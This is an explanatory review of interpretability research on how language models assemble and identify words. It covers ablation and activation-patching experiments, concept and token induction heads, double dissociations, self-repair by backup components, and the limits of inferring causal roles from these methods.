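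In the other half of the pairs, the first piece was the same, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output in layer 1 closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last one. The second step is less certain, because the last pieces differ in these pairs, so an MLP that only repeated "lder" would also move the result towards "folder". In the pairs with the same last piece, copying the MLP output closed at most 28% of the gap, in layer 2, and some of that could be the attention signal passing through.

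Both patches also changed the predictions. The table shows how often the top next token was the same as for the single-token form of the successful word.

| | Attention output, same last piece | MLP output, same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Failed split | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| After the patch | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Successful split | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| Share of the gap closed | 42% | 40% |
| Share closed by a patch from an unrelated word | 1% | 2% |

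These experiments test partial sufficiency. To test necessity, Busigin and Pinter zeroed the MLP output in layer 1 at the last piece of successful splits. Canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop from ablating any layer's MLP. Ablating the layer-0 MLP caused a similar drop, while ablating the MLP in any layer after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. The layer-1 MLP therefore contributes a good deal, but the model can partly do without it, since 0.78 is above the average of 0.65 for the worst fifth of splits. Canonicity rose smoothly as they scaled the MLP output from zero to its normal size. Busigin and Pinter take this as evidence against a simple lookup in which the MLP either finds the word or doesn't.

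Longer words show some of the same redundancy as the neurons for "an". In a word of five pieces, the middle positions pass information about the first piece towards the last. Disrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 21%, 1.6 times the sum of the drops from disrupting each one separately.

The two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but at different depths. Llama-2 and other models that encode relative positions in attention needed one to five layers for two-piece words. Models that add a learned vector for each absolute position, including two larger versions of GPT-2, needed five to ten. All of these words also exist as single tokens, because measuring canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison. It is not yet known whether models assemble rare words and names in the same way.

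### Losing a word, its meaning or facts about it

"Georgia", one of the 200 entities in the study of entity cells, can be a country or a US state. Suppose a model reads a text about the Caucasus, and after an ablation it can no longer complete "The capital of Georgia is" with "Tbilisi". It could have lost any of three things:

| What the model lost | What it can still do | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
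| The representation of the word | Process the pieces "Geor" and "gia" separately | Something unrelated |
| The meaning | Recognise "Georgia", but not tell that the text is about the country | "Atlanta" |
| The facts | Recognise the country, but not recall its capital | Another city in the region |

Counting only correct answers doesn't distinguish the three. An experimenter could tell them apart by also asking the model to repeat the name and to say whether this Georgia borders Armenia or Alabama. A model that has lost only the facts about the capital should do both correctly. A model that has lost the meaning should still repeat the name but often get the border wrong.

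Kaplan and colleagues' retrieval score and Busigin and Pinter's canonicity measure the word's representation. The capital-city test and the entity-cell experiments measure facts, and neither shows whether the model lost the word or its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa removed sense-blind neurons and measured the choice between two senses, which none of these other experiments tests.

The test word "bank" also differs from "eat" + "ing" because it is a single token. Its token vector identifies the word before the first layer, so an early MLP could be essential for recognising split words but not for recognising "bank".

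## Single and double dissociation: separate routes for tokens and concepts

A single dissociation occurs when an ablation damages one ability and spares another. Suppose that removing some attention heads stops a model from translating "chien" into "dog" but not from copying "chien". The heads may specialise in translation, or translation may simply be harder than copying, in which case almost any damage will affect it first.

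For example, suppose a model answers correctly whenever the right word's logit is higher than its closest rival's. The gap between the two logits averages 5 for copying and 1 for translation, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts in each task. An ablation that lowers every gap by 1 leaves copying accuracy at nearly 100% but cuts translation accuracy from 84% to 50%. The deficit looks selective even though the ablation reduced the gap equally in both tasks.

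A double dissociation adds a second ablation with the opposite pattern, such as one that stops the model from copying but leaves translation intact. Difficulty alone can't explain both results. Suppose that accuracy on each task depends only on how much of a single shared resource $r$ remains, and never falls when there is more of it. If translation (T) is worse after ablation A than after ablation B, and copying (C) is worse after B than after A, then

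$$f_T(r_A) < f_T(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A < r_B, \qquad f_C(r_B) < f_C(r_A) \;\Rightarrow\; r_B < r_A$$

and these two conclusions contradict each other. The tasks must therefore depend on at least two different things in the model. Ait Hou and Hwa's contrast between sense-blind and sense-selective neurons doesn't go this far, because they included no second task, such as repeating the word, that might suffer more without the sense-blind neurons.

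### Finding heads that copy tokens or whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, report a double dissociation between two groups of attention heads. They started from induction heads, which help a model repeat text it has already read. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If the word has appeared before, an induction head at a second "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. This works for any sequence of tokens, including nonsense, but not for translating "pommes de terre" into "potatoes", because their tokens don't correspond. They proposed that models also have "concept induction heads", which copy a whole word or name at once.

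They used activation patching to find these heads. In the first half of each prompt, a series of random tokens led up to a word such as "waxwing". The second half repeated the random tokens and then gave only the word's first token, "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replaced the whole first half, so there was no "waxwing" to copy. Feucht and colleagues took one head's output at the last random token before the second "w" and inserted it into the run on the corrupted prompt. The head's score is the average rise in the probability of the word's *second* token, $c_2$:

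$$\text{concept score} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of 1,024 names and other subjects from a dataset of facts. The next token at the patched position is "w", so a head that copies one token at a time would promote "w". If the head also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it is probably carrying the whole word. To find token-copying heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the words with random tokens and measured the rise in the probability of the next token.

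Single heads had tiny effects. In Llama-2-7B, the top concept head raised the probability by 0.11 percentage points and scored roughly ten times as high as the second-ranked head. The order of heads further down the ranking may therefore be partly noise.

However, the heads' attention patterns support the ranking. Token heads tend to attend to the token they are about to copy. Concept heads tend to attend to the last token of the word, where earlier studies found that models assemble the word from its pieces. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation between a head's score and the expected attention pattern was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying.

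### Removing each group of heads

Feucht and colleagues then mean-ablated the highest-ranked heads of each kind in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, replacing their outputs with averages over 1,024 ordinary documents. In each test, the model read a numbered list of ten words and the first nine entries of a parallel list, such as their English translations, and had to supply the tenth. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The table summarises the pattern in Llama-2-7B.

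| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into English | Accuracy falls | Survives |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Survives |
| Copying random tokens | Survives | Fails |
| Copying English words | Survives | Survives |
| Changing words to capitals | Survives | Survives |

The first three rows form a double dissociation. Removing token heads left synonyms unaffected, even though the intact Llama-2-7B was already bad at them. If the ablation had weakened the model in general, synonyms should have been among the first tasks to suffer, so task difficulty is an especially poor explanation for the dissociation.

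A model can copy an English word token by token or as a whole, which probably explains why it can still do so after either ablation alone. Ablating both groups at once would directly test whether each compensates for the loss of the other.

The effect of removing token heads is easier to see when the model has to copy a whole sentence. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 of them, about 3% of Llama-2-7B's heads, and asked the model to repeat a long literary sentence. The intact model copied it exactly. The ablated model wrote "comments on his lines" instead of "comments to his lines", changed "in many cases" to "many times", and moved a phrase to another position. It also left out "not without pleasure", which lost part of the meaning. With token heads removed, Llama-3-8B was asked to copy a short Python loop and instead wrote a more compact line of code that did the same thing.

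Feucht and colleagues compare this behaviour to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. One patient read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He seemed to have access to the words' meanings but not their letters.

These samples are only illustrations, and the accuracy tests are much better evidence for the two routes. Feucht and colleagues chose to ablate 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. The other models' versions of the Python loop were wrong, and Pythia-6.9B's version of the sentence was so loose that the researchers halved the number of ablated heads. When the task was to copy a list of words, Llama-2-7B wrote sentences that used some of them, and OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none.

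### Changing the word but not the language

A drop in translation accuracy shows that the model needs the concept heads, but not what they contribute. To find out, Feucht and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another. Each prompt gave five examples and then a word to translate. In one pair, the source prompt was for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the receiving prompt was for translating a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. After the patch, Llama-2-7B gave the *Chinese* word for "child", so the heads' outputs had changed the concept the model expressed but not the language.

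This worked best with about 80 heads, or 8% of the total. Ablating about 80 heads also separated translation from nonsense copying most clearly. The result is hard to explain if the heads only carry a word's form, since the Spanish word and the Chinese answer have no tokens in common.

The same experiments show why the patching was necessary. Models also have "function vector" heads, which help to signal what task the examples demonstrate. When Feucht and colleagues ablated these heads, translation suffered much as it did without the concept heads. Translation requires both a word and a target language, and accuracy falls if the model loses either, so ablation alone couldn't show which had been lost. But when they patched the function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model gave the same word in English instead of Russian, the opposite of what happened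 when they patched the concept heads.

The two groups of heads differ in their main effects, but a single head may contribute to both effects. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function vector head by a large margin. Patching function vector heads from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese also failed to change the output language to Italian.

### How far the two routes generalise

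The double dissociation is clearest in the Llama models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of nonsense, and some of the top concept heads had scored highly as token heads earlier in training. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the two functions may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models.

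The separation also weakens when every word is a single token. Removing concept heads then does less harm to translation from French, apparently because token heads can partly compensate. This matters for a single-token word like "bank", where copying the token and copying the word are much harder to tell apart because they involve the same item.

These are also attention heads, whereas Ait Hou and Hwa studied MLP neurons. The experiments show that models can move a word's meaning without the heads that copy its exact tokens. They don't show whether neurons that respond to the word help build the representation that the concept heads move.

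Translating a word that has only one sense also doesn't require the model to choose between senses. A useful extension would be to take the concept heads' outputs from prompts in which "bank" clearly means a lender or a riverside and patch them into a prompt that asks for the French translation. If the output were "banque" with the lender source and "rive" with the riverside source, the heads would be carrying the sense. If it were "banque" with both, they might be carrying only the word.

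### Random controls and damage-matched controls

A control group can make an ablation look more selective than it is. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a method from brain imaging to look for units that specialise in language. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the units whose activations most favoured sentences. Each unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after a given layer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 131,072 units. They located language-selective units in 18 models and ablated them in ten.

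In LLaMA-2-7B, removing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy on BLiMP, a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, from 85.6% to 56.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the same number of random units lowered it only to 84.5%. Removing just the top 0.125%, about 164 units, lowered accuracy to 66.9%.

This shows that the selected units matter far more than typical ones, but not that they specialise in language. After losing the top 1% of its units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". A model in that state will fail at any task that involves text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between language and other abilities seen in the human brain isn't evident in their models.

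Random units are a weak control here because removing most of them has almost no effect. Removing any group of important units would do more damage, whatever those units were important for. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units barely changed BLiMP accuracy, while removing a random 1% lowered it from 81.1% to 72.2% on average over three draws. One possible explanation is that a few units matter enormously and at least one of the larger draws included one of them.

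Ablation has smaller effects when units are selected using narrower comparisons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applied a similar method to 67 grammatical phenomena, using half of the sentence pairs for each phenomenon to select units and the other half to test them. Across seven models, removing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop per model ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. These ablations are more targeted than removing units that distinguish sentences from non-words, but comparing them with random ablations still doesn't control for how much general damage they do.

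Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, used a stronger control. They studied MLP neurons whose detector output, the number that goes into the activation function, has a distribution far from a bell curve. They call these Wasserstein neurons, after the distance they used to measure how far. Such neurons often give very different outputs for similar inputs. The three models they tested most fully use the activation function SiLU. Unlike ReLU, SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27, so a negative input can still carry information. In each layer, they took the 1% of neurons with the most unusual distributions and set only the negative inputs to the activation function to zero.

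For comparison, Kong and colleagues made the same change to the neurons with the *least* unusual distributions, adding more of them until perplexity on a Wikipedia text had risen by the same amount. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points. "Grammar" is the Targeted Syntactic Evaluation test, and "other" is the average of eight tests of science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness, calculated from the paper's scores.

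| Model | Grammar, top 1% | Grammar, matched control | Other, top 1% | Other, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29.2 | +1.5 | −3.9 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −30.0 | +2.6 | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −6.2 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −1.7 |

Llama and Mistral show a double dissociation. The top 1% of neurons matter more for grammar and the control neurons matter more for the other tests, although both interventions raised perplexity equally. Kong and colleagues could not have found the control neurons' larger effect on the other tests if they had used only random neurons as a control, because changing a random 1% in Llama left the average on those tests almost unchanged.

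In Qwen, changing the top 1% did slightly more harm on both measures. This is a single dissociation at best, since the model might have been worse overall and the grammar test more sensitive to damage. Kong and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the other models apart from some variation, which seems too generous.

Their conclusion also uses the word "grammar" broadly. The grammar test in the table covers verb agreement, reflexives like "himself", and words like "ever" that usually need a negative context. On BLiMP, which covers a wider range of grammar, the same change to Llama lowered the score by only 3.7 points, about as much as on the eight other tests. The large effect may therefore concern a few grammatical dependencies more than syntax in general.

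The matched control also has a weakness, because it compares a concentrated change to 1% of neurons with a diffuse change to 20% to 50% of them. The two interventions therefore differ in how widely the change is spread as well as in the kind of neuron they affect. A third condition would be useful, targeting another small group of influential neurons chosen without regard to the shape of their distributions.

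Kong and colleagues' examples suggest looking for effects of word-identity neurons on grammar. One Wasserstein neuron in Pythia-1.4B separates "and" from a variety of other tokens, and others separate determiners or punctuation. If some sense-blind neurons separate similar tokens, ablating them might harm the model's grammar but leave its choice between word senses intact. Testing grammatical agreement after ablating sense-blind neurons could therefore provide the evidence still missing for a double dissociation.

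### Why two routes need not be two modules

Psychologists used artificial networks to study the logic of dissociations long before anyone ablated a modern language model. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a small network to map the written form of a word to its meaning and then damaged it in different places. They had designed the network so that its activity moved step by step towards one of the meanings it had learned. After damage, it could settle on the wrong meaning even when it started from the right word.

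A network like this can misread "cat" as "cot" (a visual error), "dog" (a semantic error) or "rat" (a mixed error). Hinton and Shallice found that damage to almost any part of the network produced the characteristic error pattern of deep dyslexia. Damage near the output sometimes caused purely visual errors, although one might expect it to cause semantic errors and damage near the input to cause visual ones.

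The kind of error is therefore a poor guide to what the damaged part does, which weakens the paraphrasing examples in particular. Feucht and colleagues interpret paraphrases as what remains when the verbatim route is gone, but a model might also paraphrase after losing 32 heads of some other kind. One could test whether paraphrasing is specific to the loss of token heads by ablating random heads until copying is equally impaired and comparing the errors.

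Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules. Some patients with brain damage have more trouble reading abstract words than concrete ones, and others have the reverse problem, which neuropsychologists would traditionally attribute to a separate module for each kind of word. Plaut obtained both patterns from one network that had no such modules.

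*Commentary on Thomas*, a contribution to a debate about developmental disorders, explains how this happened. The network's feed-forward connections carried activity from spelling towards meaning, while its recurrent connections fed activity back and helped the network settle. Concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more.

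A double dissociation takes little specialisation. In a made-up example, abstract words get 80% of their support from feed-forward connections and 20% from recurrent ones, while concrete words get 40% and 60% respectively.

| Damage | Support lost by abstract words | Support lost by concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the feed-forward connections | 40% | 20% |
| Half of the recurrent connections | 10% | 30% |

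One lesion impairs performance more on the first kind of word and the other more on the second, even though both kinds use all the connections. If performance drops only once a word has lost more than a quarter of its support, each lesion impairs one kind and completely spares the other, which looks like a perfect double dissociation.

Plaut's result undermines only part of the inference. A double dissociation is still evidence against a single shared resource, and in this network it reflected a real difference between the two sets of connections. But it doesn't show that either set is *for* abstract or concrete words, because the experimenter chose those categories and they didn't match how the network divided the work.

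Kong and colleagues' results fit this pattern well. Changing the top 1% of neurons in Llama also lowered scores by nearly 4 points on tests unrelated to grammar, so these neurons probably contribute to both kinds of task in different proportions. Calling them syntax neurons would go beyond the evidence. There is stronger evidence that the concept heads have a distinct role, because their attention patterns and the patching results support it independently of the ablations. Even so, their effect on translation doesn't show that translation is their purpose, and the model may use them wherever a word's meaning has to be carried from one place to another.

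Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with one route and one mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. If an experimenter damages such a network at random hundreds of times, a few lesions will happen to hurt one task more than the other, and a few will do the reverse. Someone who sees only these extreme cases may infer two mechanisms. The risk is greatest in neuropsychology, where researchers often learn from unusual patients.

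A dissociation is stronger evidence when the experimenter chooses what to remove before measuring the deficits. Feucht and colleagues ranked attention heads on one task and tested them on others. The main pattern appeared in three of four models. Kong and colleagues chose neurons by the shape of their distributions, without using the grammar scores. An experimenter who tried many groups of "bank" neurons and reported the two with the most opposite effects would have much weaker evidence.

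The cognitive scientist Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged together with other evidence. For word identity, that evidence must include the size of each deficit. Suppose removing form detectors for "bank" abolished the model's ability to repeat the word and lowered its accuracy at choosing the word's sense by 3 points, while removing sense-selective neurons lowered that accuracy by 20 points and left repetition intact. This would be a clear double dissociation, but if the 3-point drop were real, the form detectors would still be helping the model choose the sense.

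## From an ablation result to a causal claim

Removing sense-blind neurons barely changed how GPT-2 handled the senses of a word. The direct conclusion is that the model can do without those particular neurons. It takes a longer argument to conclude that word identity doesn't drive the processing of meaning, and that argument has four premises:

1. The removed neurons carry the word's identity.
2. Removing them takes the word's identity out of the model.
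3. Nothing else in the model compensates for the loss.
4. The measurements would have registered a loss of meaning.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but if any one is false, the experiment could have given the same result even in a model that relies entirely on word identity to process meaning.

### Whether the neurons carry the word's identity

A unit that ignores a word's sense doesn't necessarily identify the word. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2's layer 8. The feature responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and they interpret it as encoding lexical form. But it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so its being on rules out only about half of them. An on/off signal conveys at most 1 bit, while identifying one of their 407 words takes about 8.7 bits.

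A probe could read the word's identity from the ablated neurons with about 85% accuracy, but a probe did equally well with random neurons. The ablated neurons therefore carry word identity as a group only in a weak sense, and ablating them is no better a test of word identity's role than ablating any other 142 neurons.

### Whether removing them removes the word

If every group of neurons carries the word's identity, removing one group leaves the others. A toy network shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose two neurons have activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are both 1 at "bank" and 0 at other words. A context signal $c$ is 1 in texts about money and 0 elsewhere. Later neurons combine them:

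$$s = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2), \qquad \text{support for "loan"} = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s + c - 1)$$

The network supports "loan" only when it has both the word and the context. With $c = 1$, the ablations give:

| Neurons removed | $a_1 + a_2$ | Word signal $s$ | Support for "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the first | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the second | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

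Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the model needs at least one of them. Larger groups can behave the same way. If 300 neurons each added 0.01 to the word signal and later neurons needed a total of 1, removing any 200 of them would have no effect, so a group of 142 would look irrelevant.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements on the intact model can't reliably distinguish a backup component from a useless one. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when removed alone, and differ only after another component is removed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows a related problem with activation patching. The measured effect of one component also includes its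 interactions with others, so a component that matters only under certain conditions can look either irrelevant or more important than it is.

Even if trained networks seldom contain exact duplicates, removing a component can do little damage because other components compensate. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference between the two names averages 2.57. When Gong and colleagues removed all three heads, the difference fell only to 2.29, as eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

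### Whether the rest of the model compensates

The second neuron in the toy network does the same thing whether or not the first is present, but GPT-2's backup heads changed their contribution after the ablation, which is an example of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured such changes in a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

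For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and later layers are recomputed. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the ablation also removes useful input to later layers.

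The compensation came partly from another attention layer, which contributed more after the ablation. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the analysis for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They defined

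$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

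Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges all the logits. Entropy neurons have the reverse effect. If the right token's logit is 15 and the enlargement is 2%, the logit gains 0.3 but loses 0.51 from the missing head, a net drop of 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Rescaling is unlikely to hide a loss of meaning, because it multiplies all logits by the same factor. At 2%, a gap of 0.41 between "loan" and "river" would grow by only 0.008.

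The rest comes from other components, including small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, the compensating neurons varied by prompt, and none was among the top ten for more than 16% of tokens.

More recent work suggests that the amount of self-repair depends heavily on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took six Pythia models and removed heads that retrieve the right name, adjusting the damage so that each model lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

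| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repaired by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Remaining loss at the output | none (a gain of 0.05) | about 0.38 |
| Normal suppression of the right name by other heads | about 1.1 | 0.2 |

The last row explains much of the difference. Both models have heads that lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict. Ablating the retrieval heads leaves these heads with less to suppress, so the right name recovers some of the logit it lost. The small model normally suppresses the name much more, so it recovers more. At a slightly larger deficit, other heads also made up about 80% of the loss that remained after this recovery in Pythia-410M, compared with about 9% in Pythia-12B. If the same is true of neurons that respond to words, a null result in GPT-2, which is smaller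 than any of these models, is less trustworthy than one in Pythia-12B.

Whether compensation undermines an ablation also depends on how it works. Suppose removing a neuron that contributes 1 to a logit difference lowers the difference by only 0.3. This could happen in two ways:

| | Neuron | Other component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, intact model | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Counterweight, neuron removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
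| Backup, intact model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, neuron removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ablation correctly measures the neuron's net contribution of 0.3 if there is a counterweight, but it understates the contribution if there is a backup, because the neuron then produced the whole effect in normal use. Comparing the model only with and without the neuron can't distinguish these cases. Weakening the neuron by half would help, since a counterweight would shrink to −0.35, while a backup that switches on only after a near-total loss would still contribute nothing.

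Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did something similar in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models had to say whether a statement was true, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons gradually from their value for a true statement to their value for a false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed almost linearly, with slopes reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of these 68 components, 52 moved against the signal and 16 with it.

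They conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that existed before the ablation. This is good evidence for the components they studied, but they used a single task and chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

Opposition also occurs more generally between neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and the reversal is stronger when the previous layer's contribution is stronger. So removing a neuron from one of these models probably also removes some of the opposition to it. This can't explain the null result in GPT-2, which doesn't show the pattern.

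Compensation is usually partial, which favors the premise. If it restored 70% of the loss, an observed drop of 1 point in sense accuracy would correspond to a drop of roughly 3.3 points without compensation, still well below the 8 points from removing sense-selective neurons. But Pythia-410M restored the entire loss in Gupta and colleagues' test, so full compensation is possible in a small model.

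These percentages also describe components that affect the output directly, which early word neurons probably don't do. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect. Their measure can't show how much of an early neuron's influence the model replaces.

### Whether the measurements would show the loss

Sense accuracy fell by 8 points after Ait Hou and Hwa removed sense-selective neurons, which is the best evidence that the test works. It can therefore detect some losses of information about sense, but it may still miss the loss of word identity.

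Other words in the sentence can also make "loan" more likely than "river", so the measure may partly test whether the model has detected the topic of the text.

An experimenter can measure how much the test depends on the word's identity by replacing "bank" with a neutral word such as "place" in the intact model's input. If sense accuracy falls from 73% to 70%, losing the word's identity can lower accuracy by only about 3 points on this test, so an ablation that lowers it by less than 1 point is weak evidence that the ablated neurons don't matter. If accuracy falls to 55%, the same ablation result is much more informative. "Place" also has some meaning of its own, so several replacement words would give a better estimate.

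### From a large effect to a causal role

If removing neurons that encode word identity badly damaged a model's handling of meaning, we could conclude that word identity drives that processing only after ruling out general damage to the model, abnormal activations and the loss of other information those neurons carry.

General damage is the easiest to control for. Earlier experiments on image classifiers and grammar neurons did this by matching the size of the disturbance or the harm it did. For a stricter control, Gong and colleagues generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the three name-copying heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the predictions. They tested whether removing each set exposed the known backup heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when they removed the name-copying heads,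 but about 40% of the time when they removed the matched sets, so equally severe damage elsewhere did not expose the backups.

Abnormal activations, part of what Li and Janson call spoofing, are harder to avoid. Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to see how far an ablation goes. For a neuron that averages $a_L$ in lender sentences and $a_R$ in riverside sentences, setting the activation to $a'$ in a lender sentence amounts to a dose of

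$$\lambda = \frac{2a' - a_L - a_R}{a_L - a_R}$$

The dose is 1 at the normal lender value, 0 halfway between the two senses, and −1 at the riverside value. Take a neuron with averages of 1.4 and 1.0:

| Ablation | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1 |
| Mean over both senses of "bank" | 1.2 | 0 |
| Typical riverside value | 1.0 | −1 |
| Mean over many words (say, 0.5) | 0.5 | −3.5 |
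| Zero | 0 | −6 |

If a later component uses lower activation of this neuron as evidence for the riverside sense, zero-ablation gives it extremely strong false evidence for that sense instead of a neutral input. Replacing the activation with its mean over many words has the same problem to a lesser degree. Some of the damage from removing sense-selective neurons could therefore come from false information about the sense. Ait Hou and Hwa's perplexity results are inconclusive on this point. Removing the neurons for sense A slightly improved predictions for sense B, as false evidence for B would, but removing the neurons for sense B slightly worsened predictions for sense A.

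The same neurons can also carry other information. A neuron that responds to "bank" may help signal that the word is a noun, and losing that signal would harm the next prediction whichever sense of the word is meant. Likewise, some of the damage from removing sense-selective neurons could come from losing the word identity they also carry. But random neurons carry word identity equally well, and removing them did less damage, so losing word identity can't account for the whole effect.

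### When a direction gives a misleading result

One could try to isolate the word's identity by changing only a few directions in activation space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that even a perfectly successful intervention of this kind can point to the wrong mechanism. A version of their toy example has three neurons. Let $x$ be 1 for the lender sense and −1 for the riverside sense:

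$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first neuron carries the sense but has no effect on the output. The second can affect it but is always zero, so only the third contributes to the output. The direction halfway between the first two, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, doesn't involve the third neuron.

| Intervention in a lender sentence | Activations | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
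| Copy the third neuron from a riverside sentence | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Copy only direction $v$ from a riverside sentence | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Set the third neuron to zero | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Project out direction $v$ | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Copying $v$ reverses the output as completely as copying the third neuron, and projecting $v$ out abolishes the output. Both effects arise because the intervention activates the second neuron, which the network never uses. The first neuron has no connection to the output, so we can expose the problem by removing it from $v$ and copying only the second neuron. This changes nothing, because the second neuron is zero in both sentences.

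Makelov and colleagues reported directions like this in GPT-2. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that some intuitively correct explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Even if the reply is right about GPT-2, the toy example shows that a large effect alone doesn't prove that the model normally uses a direction. This matters for Ait Hou and Hwa's lexical identity subspace. Nobody has yet tested whether removing it changes the model's choice of sense.

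Several explanations can also fit all the available data equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. The counterweight and backup example shows how this can happen with an ablation. New interventions can rule out some explanations, but an explanation that fits one ablation may not be the only one that does.

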